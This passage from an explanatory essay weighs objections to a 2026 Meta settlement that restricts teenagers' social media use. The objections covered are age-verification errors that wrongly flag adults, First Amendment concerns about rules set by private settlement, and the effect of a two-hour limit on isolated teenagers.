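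Those targets cover only one kind of mistake. A company that tries hard not to miss any minors will also flag more adults. Suppose a platform has ten adults for every teenager and wrongly classes 2% of the adults as minors. For every thousand teenagers, it would restrict 200 adults, who would have to prove their age to get their accounts back. The loss of privacy therefore falls partly on adults, whom the restrictions were not meant to protect.

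Keller objects mainly to how the rules came about. The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, bars many of the laws that states have proposed for social media. A private settlement can achieve the same result without a court deciding whether it is constitutional, and the teenagers whose access it limits had no chance to object. One reply is that Meta agreed to the terms, and that a two-hour limit applies whatever a teenager reads or posts. This reply is weaker for teenagers, who did not agree to the terms. Holly Grosshans of the campaign group Common Sense Media told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that the agreement was imperfect but contained many protections the group had sought across the country.

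The last objection is that limits take companionship away from teenagers who have little of it. This is a much stronger argument against a ban than against a two-hour limit. Two hours leaves room for moderate use, which Scientific American (2026) and the *World Happiness Report* both associate with higher wellbeing than no use. The limit would mainly hurt teenagers whose only friends are online and who talk to them all evening. Time with friends and time on recommended videos count toward the same limit, so if the engine keeps them watching for the first two hours, they have no time left for their friends. A limit on the recommended feed alone would avoid this, and the platform would have no reason to keep them on the feed once the time had run out.
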